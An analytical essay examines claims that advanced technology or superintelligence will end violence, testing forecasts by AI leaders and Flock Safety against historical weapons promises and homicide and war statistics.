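# Whether advanced technology would eliminate violence, and the vulnerabilities it creates

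## What is claimed, and how to state it so that it can be tested

The claim that advanced technology will end violence comes mostly from people who write about artificial intelligence and the long-term future. They expect machines much smarter than humans to remove the reasons for fighting, make attacks fail, or stop attackers before they strike. Critics reply that anything powerful enough to do this could also hurt people in new ways, especially if whoever controls it turned against the people it protects. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly about what their terms mean, so this section defines the terms first.

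### Terms

Violence is the intentional use of force by one agent to injure, kill or coerce another. The agent may be a person, a gang, a government or a machine. Floods, viruses and ordinary car crashes are not violence. The definition includes justified force, so a guard who pins down a would-be murderer also uses violence. Taken literally, a promise to end all violence therefore rules out much of what protectors do.

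A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that early forms of it could emerge within a couple of years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (2026). The Singularity is the point at which AI that improves AI changes the world faster than people can foresee. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, placed its start immediately after the first intelligence above the human level and argued that nobody can put an upper limit on what such an intelligence could do. His argument is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of either peace or ruin.

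An upload is a mind that runs on a computer instead of in a brain. Most of humanity lives this way in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, which Yudkowsky discusses at length. Uploads matter here because they could also be victims of violence. Yudkowsky worried that the rulers of a closed community of uploads might create and torture trillions of minds, and a count of assaults on human bodies would not include that torture.

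A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says this agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. A world government on Earth would not be one if there were independent space colonies within reach. The people under a singleton may or may not be free or well treated.

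### Direct and structural violence

Johan Galtung, a Norwegian peace researcher, objected to so narrow a definition of violence in *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969). If violence is only deliberate bodily harm, and peace is its absence, he argued, then "highly unacceptable social orders would still be compatible with peace". He proposed that violence is present whenever some influence keeps people's bodily and mental condition below what it could have been, given the knowledge and resources of the time. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis in 1969, when medicine could prevent it, was violence, but one in the eighteenth century would hardly count because it may have been unavoidable. He thought deaths in earthquakes might also count as violence once people learned how to avoid them.

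Galtung calls violence personal or direct when a person does the harm. He calls it structural when nobody in particular does the harm and it comes from the way a society distributes medicine, schooling, income and the power to decide. A husband who beats his wife commits direct violence, while Galtung's example of structural violence is a million husbands who keep a million wives in ignorance.

A country where nobody has struck anybody for a century, but where the rich live twice as long as the poor, has ended violence under the narrow definition but not under Galtung's. He used nearly this case to make his point.

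The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Galtung noted that violence may increase because the potential rises, without anyone's condition getting worse. Suppose a superintelligence finds a treatment that stops ageing, and its owners sell the treatment to only a tenth of the population although they could supply everyone. Most deaths from old age, which did not count as violence before the discovery, would then count as structural violence, without anyone committing direct violence. Any technology that expands what is possible faster than it improves what people actually get will have this effect.

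Galtung's definition also covers some methods of keeping the peace. He counts imprisonment, indoctrination and threats as violence, and he argues that displaying weapons may count even if no one is hit, because it constrains what others do. A peace that rested on deterrence, or on reshaping people's minds without their agreement, could therefore qualify as nonviolent under the narrow definition but not under Galtung's.

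The philosopher C. A. J. Coady attacked the broad definition in *Morality and Political Violence* (2008), and the paper *Structural Violence* defends Galtung against each of Coady's criticisms. The narrow definition makes forecasts easier to judge because people can count killings and assaults. To count structural violence, they must first estimate how well everyone could have lived, an idea Galtung called "highly problematic" where mental harm is concerned. It makes sense to use "violence" for direct violence and "structural violence" for Galtung's sense. But a forecaster can be right about direct violence while avoidable deaths accumulate, so an assessor should ask for both counts.

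### Decline, impossibility and perfect safety

Someone who predicts the end of violence may mean that violence would fall, that it would become impossible, or that people would be perfectly safe. Each claim needs different evidence.

Whether violence has declined is a question about rates, which statistics can settle. A country that cut its killings by 99 percent, from 10,000 a year to 100, would have done something extraordinary, but it would not have eliminated violence.

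The claim that violence would be impossible covers every attacker and every method, including methods nobody has thought of yet, so a single successful attack refutes it. No record of decline, however long, can establish it, because a century without a murder could also occur if murder had only become very rare. The claim needs an argument that explains what stops the next attempt and why that safeguard cannot fail.

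Perfect safety is a still broader claim. It also requires that nobody be hurt by fires, falls, asteroids or software faults, which can cause harm without an attacker. A proof that no human could ever injure another would not show that the machine preventing such injuries will never hurt anyone, by mistake or on purpose.

People mix these three claims in ordinary speech. Garrett Langley runs Flock Safety, an American company that sells licence plate cameras to police forces, businesses and neighbourhoods. On a podcast from Intercontinental Exchange, the interviewer asked him about the company's website slogan, "Eliminate crime in your community". Langley answered that crime in his home city of Atlanta had "gotten a lot better", and that he had wanted a company whose mission was "to guarantee safety". The exchange combined claims of elimination and decline with a guarantee. According to Flock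 Safety (2026), he argued at the TED2026 conference that safety should be a right, which is a moral claim rather than a forecast.

### What the claimants promise

The boldest versions of the claim are more than twenty years old. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky gave what he called a snap summary of the goal, which included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". Illness and accidents can cause pain and death, as attackers can, so this is close to perfect safety, except for harms that people choose.

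Six months later, on a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, sketched a world where "there's a rule that says you can't hurt someone without their consent". He left the mechanism open. A superintelligence that acts as the operating system of the physical world, which he called a Sysop, might foresee the violation and refuse it. Reality might run on low-level rules, with no mind behind them, that do not permit the interaction. Or the first friendly superintelligence might have adjusted the laws of physics. He argued that the difference hardly matters apart from its effect on human psychology. In this pure form of the impossibility claim, hurting someone without their consent is as impossible as walking through a wall.

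Yudkowsky called the post's scenario a prediction and "not a *decision*", and he left it to the first friendly superintelligence to judge whether the world needed anything like it. In June he had thought it likely that such a superintelligence would choose a Sysop. In December he also allowed that giving everyone unrestricted technology might turn out to threaten nobody, for reasons people cannot yet understand. He wrote that the scenario was useful because it let people say "there are no known unsolvable problems between us and the Singularity". The argument is therefore that if war between enhanced beings is a danger, at least one remedy is conceivable. It does not follow that anyone could build the remedy, or that it would work as described.

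The heads of today's AI companies have mostly promised less. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long, optimistic essay published in October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supposes that AI has greatly reduced disease, poverty and inequality, and then writes, "Humans are still a threat to each other." He sees "no strong reason" to think AI will favour peace in the way he expects it to favour health. AI can help both sides of a conflict, and better propaganda and surveillance might even strengthen autocrats. He proposes that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that support it. If that worked, the result would be peace under a dominant alliance, with the weapons still in place.

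In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei summarizes his earlier essay more optimistically than its text supports. He recalls having suggested that AI could contribute to "enormous advances" in several fields, including "global peace." Neither essay claims that violence would do more than decline.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, was similarly careful in a TIME interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). He described "radical abundance", with energy at almost no cost, fresh water from desalination plants and minerals from asteroids. He suggested this would remove scarcity, which he called "a major source of conflict" but not the only one. He said people would "probably" still want power, and politics would have to deal with that.

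Elon Musk told Tesla's shareholders in November 2025 that the company's humanoid robot would "actually eliminate poverty", according to Sherwood News' *The wildest stuff Elon Musk said at Tesla's shareholder meeting*. This is a promise about violence only if we also assume that poverty is what makes people violent. At the same meeting, he suggested that a robot could follow convicted offenders to stop them reoffending, an idea The Independent likened to Robocop.

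Four proposed means lie behind statements like these:

- Plenty: machines make goods so cheap that people have little left to fight over.
- Defence: protective technology gets so far ahead of weapons that attacks fail.
- Surveillance: cameras, sensors and software reveal an attack early enough for someone to stop it.
- A guardian: a superintelligence controls the physical world closely enough to refuse harmful acts.

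Hassabis relies on plenty, Langley on surveillance, and Yudkowsky's Sysop is a guardian.

### Turning a promise into a test

An assessor should ask five questions about any claim of this kind. Whose violence does it cover, and does that include violence by governments and by the protector? How low would the rate of violence fall? How would the technology reduce violence? Without an answer to that, one can't tell the technology's effect from a fall that would have happened anyway. How long would the result last? Who controls the system that produces it?

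Langley's forecast is vague enough to need all five. In 2025 he told *Forbes* that in less than ten years Flock's cameras, on poles and drones, would "eradicate almost all crime in the U.S.", according to Techdirt's *Flock Safety Claims It Can Rid The US Of Crime*. The opening of the *Forbes* article, reprinted in HSToday's *AI Startup Flock Thinks It Can Eliminate All Crime In America*, says his goal is to prevent all crime. With the word "almost", his forecast is of a very large decline in crime rather than its elimination.

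Crime is also not the same as violence, since tax fraud is nonviolent and a war can be lawful. Techdirt quotes Langley describing the average criminal he expects the cameras to catch as nonviolent and between 16 and 24. His forecast could prove nearly right for shoplifting even if the murder rate stayed about the same.

His main evidence concerns crimes already committed, of which he estimates the cameras help to solve a million a year. *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026) describes one such success. After a gunman killed two people at Brown University in December 2025, police in Providence searched the records of more than 70 Flock cameras, identified his rental car and traced him within a week. The cameras helped only after the killings. For the forecast to hold, they must prevent attacks, either because would-be attackers expect to be caught and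 hold back, or because the police arrive first.

The main question the forecast leaves open is who would control the technology. Gioino reports that a Florida police officer made more than 700 unauthorised searches for his estranged wife's car before his arrest in August 2026. Langley says local communities decide who may share the data and how long to keep it. But the inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Department found an agreement that lets Flock keep data for five years and use it for any purpose. The coverage is also not permanent, since 82 Flock contracts ended early between August 2021 and May 2026.

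Here is the forecast beside a version that could fail.

| Question | Forecast as reported | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Whose violence? | "Crime" | Homicide, rape, robbery and serious assault in the United States, whoever commits them, police officers included |
| Down to what rate? | "Almost all" gone | At least 95 percent below the 2025 rate per resident, according to death records and victim surveys |
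| By what means? | Cameras, fixed and airborne | Violence falls faster where communities install the cameras than in similar places that do not |
| For how long? | Within ten years; nothing about afterwards | Reached by 2035 and held for the following ten years |
| Under whose control? | Not stated | An auditor independent of Flock and the police checks every search and publishes the abuses |

The figure of 95 percent is only one reading of "almost all". Langley could pick another, provided he picked it in advance.

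A first check of the forecast is possible before 2035. A 95 percent fall over ten years equals a steady fall of about 26 percent a year, because 0.74 to the tenth power is roughly 0.05. At that pace, the rate in 2028 would be about 41 percent of the rate in 2025. A slow start would not refute the forecast, but violence would have to fall much faster later. If it had not fallen at all by 2030, it would have to drop by about 45 percent in each of the next five years. The forecast would be wrong if violence had fallen by only 60 percent by 2035, though that would still be a remarkable gain in public safety.

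## Checking earlier promises and the record of violence

Nobody can check Langley's forecast before 2035. But inventors have been promising to end war since at least the 1860s, and most of their promises are now old enough to check. They relied mainly on weapons, which they expected to stop people from fighting by making it look hopeless or ruinous. Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies with military superiority rests partly on the same expectation, so the earlier cases are relevant to it.

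### Inventions that promised peace

Richard Gatling, an Indianapolis businessman, patented a hand-cranked gun with revolving barrels in November 1862. In an 1863 sales brochure, which HistoryNet quotes in an article from *Military History Quarterly*, he predicted that no troops could stand up to it, because "men will not fight on such terms of inequality". In an 1877 letter he recalled a more modest aim. He had watched soldiers leave for the Civil War and come back dead, mostly from disease. He reasoned that if one man with a machine could do the work of a hundred, armies would shrink and fewer men would fall ill. The press repeated both ideas. Scientific American's *Improvement in Battery Guns, Blasting on the Pacific Railroad* predicted that the gun would shorten wars, reduce the number of troops and "deter nations from going to war".

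The gun came too late and in numbers too small to affect the Civil War. HistoryNet says Gatling offered it only to the Union during the war, but American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun* (2025) says he was willing to sell to the Confederacy too. He later sold it to governments from Egypt to Japan, which undermined his own argument, since the terms stop being unequal once both sides own the weapon. Where only one side had the gun, the other often fought anyway. In 1879 a single British Gatling killed 473 Zulus within minutes, by American Heritage's account. Armies did not shrink either. The First World War mobilized more than 60 million men.

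Hiram Maxim's gun of 1884 needed no crank, because the recoil of each shot loaded and fired the next. Maxim does not seem to have hoped at first that it would bring peace. He told *The Times* in 1915 that an acquaintance had advised him to get rich by helping Europeans cut each other's throats (Shain, 1998, *Sir Hiram Maxim and His Gun*). But in 1897 the *New York Times* argued that such guns made rulers think harder before going to war, and called them "peace-producing and peace-retaining terrors" (quoted in LaFrance, 2016, *People Thought Machine Guns Might Prevent Wars*). Maxim's brother Hudson called the quick-firing gun "the greatest life-saving instrument ever invented" (Maxim, 1915, *Defenseless America*).

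A year after the *New York Times* article, an army of 60,000 attacked a British and Egyptian force that had Maxim guns at Omdurman in Sudan. Shain puts the dead at 11,000 among the attackers and 48 on the other side. The attackers fought despite this inequality. *The Man Behind the Killing Machine*, in Invention & Technology, reports Maxim's remark that only a barbarian would send soldiers against his gun, but European generals did so throughout the four years of the First World War. Germany had 12,500 machine guns when the war began and 100,000 when it ended.

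Shain also describes a case in which the threat worked much as Gatling had imagined. Cecil Rhodes, then prime minister of the Cape Colony, visited an African chief named Sigcau, had a Maxim gun mow down a field of maize in front of him, and told him the same would happen to his tribe if it caused more trouble. The tribe caused no more trouble, but under this peace Rhodes could dictate terms to Sigcau, and Galtung would have called the threat itself violence.

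Alfred Nobel, who made his fortune from explosives, thought the threat of mutual destruction would end war. "My factories may well put an end to war before your congresses," he told Bertha von Suttner, an Austrian peace campaigner. Andrews, writing for History.com, dates the remark to an 1890 letter, while Suttner remembered it from a conversation in Zurich in 1892. Nobel reasoned that civilized nations would disband their armies once two forces could annihilate each other in a second. His own explosives never came near that power, so they did not properly test the idea. He was also less committed to it than the quotation suggests. In January 1893 he wrote to Suttner that war would become impossible if all states agreed to turn on the first aggressor, a political remedy that requires no new explosive.

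Some popular versions of these claims deserve no weight. QuoteWise credits Nobel with saying that his dynamite would bring peace sooner than "a thousand world conventions", but gives no source. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Machine Guns* (1942) reports only as hearsay that Gatling wanted to "make war impossible". Writers attribute nearly the same line to Maxim, usually without a source.

Orville Wright did write, in a letter of June 1917, that he and his brother had expected the aeroplane to "make further wars practically impossible". The French Peace Society had given them medals for the invention. Futility Closet's *Forward and Back* (2015) reprints the letter, and Discerning History's *How Airplanes Would Make War Impossible* (2015) traces it to the brothers' published papers. The Wrights had reasoned that surprise attacks could no longer win wars, presumably because pilots would see them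 coming. They thought a government would then have to wear its enemy down, and that no country would start such a war against an equal.

The first half of this reasoning describes the Western Front fairly well. Armies of similar strength wore each other down for years. The second half was wrong, because governments entered the war anyway and kept fighting once they could see what kind of war it was. In an April 1917 interview with *Harper's*, quoted by HistoryNet, Wright still thought the aeroplane would tend to make war impossible. By August 1946 he had changed his mind. "I once thought the aeroplane would end wars," he wrote in a letter excerpted by Mayday Magazine, and he now doubted that even the aeroplane and the atomic bomb together could do it. He blamed ambitious rulers, who would sacrifice their people for a little fame. A weapon that makes war ruinous for a country may not deter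 a ruler who expects others to suffer the consequences. The political scientist James Fearon later argued that even leaders who would gain from a settlement can fail to reach one.

In *A Machine to End War*, written with Viereck, the inventor Nikola Tesla admitted that he had once hoped to stop war by making it more destructive. Smithsonian Magazine's *Nikola Tesla's Amazing Predictions for the 21st Century* dates the article to February 1935. "But I found that I was mistaken," Tesla said, because he had underestimated people's combative instinct. He now proposed to make attacks fail. A large plant would project a stream of tiny particles and destroy any men or machines that came within 200 miles. If every country had one, he argued, no country could invade another, and war would lose its purpose.

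Nobody built Tesla's machine, so his promise remains untested. An article on Tesla Universe observed that inventors had by then repeatedly announced death rays without a convincing demonstration. Tesla insisted that his device was not a death ray, since it used particles. He also conceded that battleships could carry some of the equipment, which makes it less purely defensive than he claimed. He expected several destructive wars before the world accepted it, and he expected it to make every nation immune to attack within a century, by 2035, the same deadline as Langley's.

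The atomic bomb came closest to meeting Nobel's condition. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued that the chief purpose of armed forces must change from winning wars to averting them. Attacking a country is suicidal if it can still destroy the attacker after a first strike. The bomb has a far better record than the machine gun. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other openly, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

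Nuclear deterrence has not ended war. Nuclear powers have still fought countries without the bomb, including in Vietnam and Ukraine. Argentina, which had no bomb, seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, a nuclear power. India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, fought each other in 2025, according to *UCDP*, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's summary of that year's figures. And deterrence works only because its failure would be so terrible. A single failure could kill more people than the Second World War.

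### What six inventions can show

Five of these six inventions came into use, and none ended war. If each had had a 45 percent chance of ending war, all five would still have failed about one time in twenty (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). So the count alone doesn't rule out quite a good chance for the next candidate.

The five are also not a fair sample. People remember Gatling's brochure because of what happened afterwards, while a lock or a lamp that made some town a little safer leaves no famous quotation. We can't observe a twentieth century without machine guns or aircraft, so we can tell from the record that war continued, but not whether these inventions made it rarer or more common overall. The bomb in particular may have prevented a third world war, but that wouldn't mean it always will.

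The cases are more informative about mechanisms. Gatling made a general claim about how men behave when they have no chance, and Omdurman contradicts it. He also assumed that the advantage would last, even though he was selling the gun to any buyer. The Wrights assumed that the people who decide on war would weigh all the losses it would cause. Anyone who expects superintelligence to bring peace by making resistance hopeless relies on some of these assumptions, and should explain why they would hold this time.

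A machine that physically stopped every attack would be different because it would not depend on what attackers feared or hoped. Tesla proposed such a machine, but nobody built it, so the history of weapons includes no direct test of one.

### The long fall in homicide

The longest statistical series suggests that violence has declined a great deal without any invention ending it. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner, 2003) collects several hundred estimates of European homicide rates from coroners' rolls, court records and later national statistics. For England, the average falls from about 23 killings a year per 100,000 people in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries to about 7 in the sixteenth, 1.5 in the eighteenth and slightly under 1 in the twentieth. The rest of western Europe followed a similar path, with Italy well behind. The medieval figures are rough because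 historians have to estimate both unrecorded killings and the size of the population, but the errors would have to be enormous to account for a roughly 25-fold difference.

The psychologist Steven Pinker used this series in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) as part of his argument that nearly every kind of violence had declined over the long run, including tribal raiding, judicial torture, wars between great powers and the beating of children. He attributed the decline mostly to trade, states that keep order, the growing influence of women, wider sympathy and better reasoning. He thought printing might have helped, because reading about other people's lives makes it easier to sympathize with them. But he thought that weapons and wealth, though they matter, didn't consistently raise or lower violence. So the best-known case for a decline in violence gives little support to the idea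 that better technology brings peace by itself.

Pinker's treatment of war depends heavily on adjusting for population. The Second World War killed about 55 million people, more than any other event on his list of atrocities, but it ranks ninth when deaths are measured as a share of everyone alive at the time. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China ranks first, with 36 million deaths, equivalent to 429 million in the mid-twentieth century. The 36 million figure comes from the difference between two Chinese censuses, and part of that difference may be households that officials were no longer able to count. The adjustment is reasonable because a rate measures the risk to each person, but it multiplies any error in the older numbers.

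### Why a long peace is weak evidence

A homicide rate combines many small events, so luck tends to average out. It averages out less in war deaths, because a single war can kill more people than all the other wars of its century combined. Statisticians call such data heavy-tailed.

Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018). According to the curve he fitted to the larger ones, a war with ten times as many battle deaths is only about 3.4 times as rare. Of 100 wars that each kill at least 10,000 soldiers, about 30 would therefore kill at least 100,000, about 9 at least a million and about 3 at least 10 million. Those 3 would kill at least 30 million soldiers, probably more than the other 97 combined. A historian whose sample missed them would badly underestimate how deadly war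 is.

Quiet periods are hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose war kills 100,000 people in an ordinary year, but each year also has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills 50 million. The long-run average is then about 600,000 deaths a year. The chance of 80 years without a catastrophe is 0.99^80, or about 45 percent. People who lived through those 80 years would put the average at 100,000 and might well conclude that the world had become safer, although the risk had never changed. At the usual statistical standard of one in twenty, they would need about 300 quiet years before they could reject luck as the explanation.

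Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2016) pressed this objection in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts*. They took estimates of deaths in wars over 2,000 years, allowed for errors in the historical reports, and capped the possible toll of any war at the world's population. They estimated that the true average death toll of large wars was considerably higher than the simple average of past wars. They also found no trend in the time between such wars, and concluded that the data do not support the claim of a "long peace".

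Clauset asked how often a world with an unchanging risk of war would produce a stretch as calm as the one after 1945, and found that such stretches are not unusual. He estimated that the calm would have to last another 100 to 140 years, into the twenty-second century, before it counted as a statistically significant trend.

This does not prove that the risk has stayed the same, because very large wars are so rare that it takes a long time to tell a real improvement from a lucky run. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård (2020), in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels*, used a method designed to detect a change in the distribution of battle deaths, and found evidence that wars became less deadly from around the middle of the twentieth century. Whether the risk has fallen is still an open question for war, though it no longer is for homicide in western Europe.

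A promise to end war is hard to check. Even if a technology removed all risk of a great war tomorrow, we might need a century or more of death statistics to confirm that.

### Violence today, in counts and in rates

The Uppsala programme counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its series began in 1946. Eight of these were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. About 244,600 people died in organized violence, which covers these conflicts, fighting between armed groups such as drug cartels, and deliberate attacks on civilians. *Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026), a paper from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reports more than 255,000 deaths using the same programme's data. The difference barely changes the rate.

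The UN Statistics Division's *Peace, justice and strong institutions* gives a worldwide homicide rate of 5.9 victims per 100,000 people in 2015 and 5.1 in 2024. The table below compares deaths from homicide and organized violence, using a world population of about 7.4 billion in 2015 and 8.2 billion in 2024 and 2025. The homicide counts are calculated from the rates, and the first of the three parts of organized violence is the total minus the other two.

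| Kind of killing | Deaths in the year | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Organized violence, 2025 | 244,600 | 3.0 |
| – battles in conflicts involving a state | 153,600 | 1.9 |
| – deliberate attacks on civilians | 76,500 | 0.9 |
| – fighting between non-state groups | 14,500 | 0.2 |
| Homicide, 2015 | 437,000 | 5.9 |
| Homicide, 2024 | 418,000 | 5.1 |

Even in one of the most violent years for conflict since the Cold War, homicide probably killed more people than organized violence did. Adding the two rates gives about 8 per 100,000, but this may count some victims twice. Our World in Data's *Homicides* (2025) explains that the UN's definition of homicide includes terrorist killings, and the SDG Index describes the definition as covering gang violence and killing by armed groups, but not killing in armed conflict. A cartel's victims in Mexico could therefore appear in both series. If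 every death in the last two parts of organized violence were also a recorded homicide, the combined rate would be about 7. The true figure is probably between 7 and 8, though the homicide data are a year older than the data on organized violence. Neither series includes most of the deaths that governments cause through famine or in camps, which numbered in the tens of millions in the twentieth century.

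Counts and rates can show different trends. Between 2015 and 2024 the homicide rate fell by 14 percent, but the world's population grew, so the number of victims fell by only about 4 percent. According to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), the number of prisoners rose from 11.1 million to 11.6 million over the same years, while the rate fell from 150 to 145 per 100,000 people. Critics of prisons could therefore cite the rising count and defenders the falling rate, and both would be accurate.

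The number of conflicts can also mislead because a border clash and an invasion each count as one. The war between Russia and Ukraine was one of 65 conflicts in 2025 but caused about 62 percent of that year's battle-related deaths. The number of conflicts can also reach a record while the risk of dying in one is well below its peak. In 1950, the first year of the Korean War, there were roughly 20 battle deaths per 100,000 people worldwide, about ten times the rate in 2025.

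Sources sometimes seem to disagree. The UN Statistics Division opens its page with "Violence is declining" and reports that documented civilian deaths in conflict fell by 23 percent in 2025, from 48,011 to 37,163. The Uppsala programme reports that deaths from deliberate attacks on civilians rose by more than 400 percent that year, to about 76,500, mainly because of massacres around the Sudanese city of El Fasher. Documented deaths could have fallen while actual deaths rose, partly because the UN counts deaths it can document directly, and these are hardest to document where a massacre has just taken place. The UN also could not determine whether another 13,165 of the dead were civilians. Its total for 2024 was unusually high, partly because records became accessible after the change of regime in Syria, and many of those deaths probably happened in earlier years.

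The homicide figures seem more reliable, although the UN warns that data are sparse for several countries in sub-Saharan Africa. The overall figures also don't show that the rate for women fell only half as fast as the rate for men, or that partners or relatives killed almost 60 percent of female homicide victims in 2024.

The world's homicide rate has fallen 14 percent in the nine years since 2015, or about 1.6 percent a year. For the testable version of Langley's forecast to come true, violence in the United States would have to fall about 26 percent a year. If it fell only as fast as the global homicide rate has, a 95 percent drop would take around 185 years.

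### How much of the decline technology caused

Nobody has a reliable figure for technology's share of the long decline in homicide. England's rate had already fallen to about 1.5 per 100,000 people a year by the eighteenth century, before modern police forces, the electric telegraph or anaesthetics, so these can't explain the early decline. Guns were also becoming better and cheaper while the rate fell. Eisner and other historians have looked for the causes in stronger states, which punished private revenge, and in changing ideas of honour and self-control.

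Present-day differences between regions also suggest that access to technology does not by itself determine the murder rate. In 2024 the homicide rate was 19.3 per 100,000 people in Latin America and the Caribbean, more than twenty times the rate of 0.9 in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, although people in both regions have phones, cameras and cars. Technology may still matter, since police can use the same camera well or badly. The UN links Latin America's high rate to organized crime and gangs.

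There is a strong case that one technology, medicine, has reduced murder by saving people after they are attacked. *Murder and Medicine* (Harris et al., 2002) compared American police records of murders and aggravated assaults from 1960 to 1999. The murder rate hardly changed, going from about 5 to about 6 per 100,000 people, while the rate of recorded aggravated assaults almost quadrupled, from about 86 to about 334. Of the murders and assaults combined, the share that ended in death fell from 5.6 percent to 1.7 percent.

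Harris and colleagues attributed the fall to faster ambulances, trauma centres and better surgery, some of it learned on battlefields. They found that attacks were less often fatal in counties with better access to hospital care. They estimated that with the medicine of 1960, the United States would have had 45,000 to 70,000 murders a year in the late 1990s, instead of the actual 15,000 to 20,000.

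The weak point is the count of assaults. American police came to record more of the attacks that people reported, and to class more of them as serious. If police in 1960 would have ignored many of the extra assaults in the 1999 figures, part of the apparent fall in deadliness comes from changes in recording. Surveys that ask people whether anyone has attacked them, which began in 1973, do not show the same steep rise in assaults. Progress in saving victims may also have slowed in later years. Philip Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Constant Lethality of Gunshot Injuries From Firearm Assault*, found that the share of American gunshot victims who died did not change between 2003 and 2012. The estimate of up to 70,000 murders is therefore probably too high, although four decades of trauma care very likely saved some lives.

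Medicine can't explain the older decline in the same way. England's homicide rate had already fallen to about a fifteenth of its medieval level by the eighteenth century, when surgeons could do little for a stab wound to the abdomen. People must have been attacking each other less often, or at least less dangerously. Murder figures alone can't establish this for the twentieth century, because the same number of murders may result from many more attacks.

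This matters for judging promises about superintelligence because medicine is one of the fields its advocates most expect it to improve. If doctors could save every victim who reached a hospital with a living brain, homicides would fall by a large fraction, perhaps enough to fulfill a forecast like Langley's if only deaths were counted. But people might still stab and shoot each other as often as before, or more often if attackers expected hospitals to heal the wounds quickly.

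## Testing whether plenty or changed minds would remove the motives

Better surgery could reduce murders without making anyone less willing to attack. Two other proposals are meant to reduce that willingness. One is to make everybody so rich that they have nothing to gain from fighting. The other is to change people's minds, with drugs, genes or machines, so that they no longer want to hurt each other.

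### The argument from scarcity

The argument for plenty is that people fight over land, food, fuel and money because there isn't enough for everyone, and that advanced AI will remove the reason to fight by making such things nearly free. Hassabis holds a cautious form of this view, in which scarcity is one major source of conflict among others. Some Singularity enthusiasts argue that all wars come from scarcity, and that rulers who realized plenty was coming would see that war is pointless and could change their behaviour now. When critics object that the world's population keeps growing, these enthusiasts answer that space holds enough matter and energy for everyone.

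Even if machines could produce so much, which critics usually doubt, violence would end only if people never fought for anything the machines don't supply. We can check today whether people's motives for violence are that limited.

Some evidence suggests that plenty would reduce violence. *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, found that civil wars from 1945 to 1999 began much more often in poor countries. A country with $1,000 less income per person had about 41 percent higher odds of a civil war starting in a given year. Fearon and Laitin thought this was mainly because poor countries have weak governments and police forces, which rebels can survive against. If so, plenty might reduce civil war mainly by paying for better government.

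People can get richer without becoming more peaceful. Some of the richest countries in the world went to war in 1914, and the American murder rate roughly doubled between 1960 and 1974 while average incomes rose by around two-fifths. We can't tell from these cases what unlimited wealth would do.

### Which motives plenty would touch

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes named three causes of quarrel in *Leviathan* (1651). People attack for gain, for safety when they fear others will attack them, and for reputation. He wrote that they fight for reputation over trifles such as "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

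Pinker lists five motives for violence in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*: predation, dominance, revenge, sadism and ideology. Predation is violence as a practical means to something else. Pinker uses "ideology" to mean a shared belief, usually in some perfect future, that seems to justify any amount of killing. His predation and dominance are close to Hobbes's gain and reputation, so the two lists contain six different motives between them.

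| Motive | Who lists it | What plenty would do |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, or predation | Both | Remove most of the reason, where people want material goods |
| Fear of attack | Hobbes | Little, since a rich neighbour can also afford weapons |
| Reputation, or dominance | Both | Little, since rank stays scarce |
| Revenge | Pinker | Little, except where the original injury was a theft |
| Sadism | Pinker | Nothing |
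| Ideology | Pinker | Perhaps leave fewer desperate recruits |

Only the first of these motives depends mainly on material scarcity. The ideological motive might even grow stronger, because the promise of a world without want is itself utopian. Someone who thought a few opponents stood between humanity and endless plenty could feel justified in killing them.

Rank stays scarce however much machines produce. The economist Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), called such things positional goods, because their value to one person depends on other people not having them. Even if everyone's income rises tenfold, only a tenth of the population can be in the richest tenth, and only one person at a time can be president. Some other goods are scarce because people want one particular thing and will not accept a copy. If a superintelligence built perfect replicas of the Temple Mount in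 Jerusalem, neither Jews nor Muslims would take one in exchange for the original. Plenty also wouldn't remove the motive of a man who kills his wife because she is leaving him, since he doesn't want a different wife.

A defender of plenty could reply that a rich society offers more ways to be admired. The best chess player in town need not envy the best singer, and virtual worlds could create millions of new contests to win. This would probably ease some rivalries, but it would do less to ease rivalry over political power, because whoever holds that power can make rules for everyone else.

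### Removing every killing for gain

We can roughly test how much motives other than gain matter by taking homicide records, removing every killing that might have been for gain, and counting the rest.

The FBI's *Expanded Homicide Data* for 2006 classed 16.3 percent of American murder victims as killed in connection with another felony, such as robbery or rape, and 26.1 percent as killed in arguments. The circumstances of 34.8 percent were unknown. If the unknown cases resembled the others, the felony share was 25 percent (16.3 ÷ 65.2), and removing all those killings would leave 75 percent of murders.

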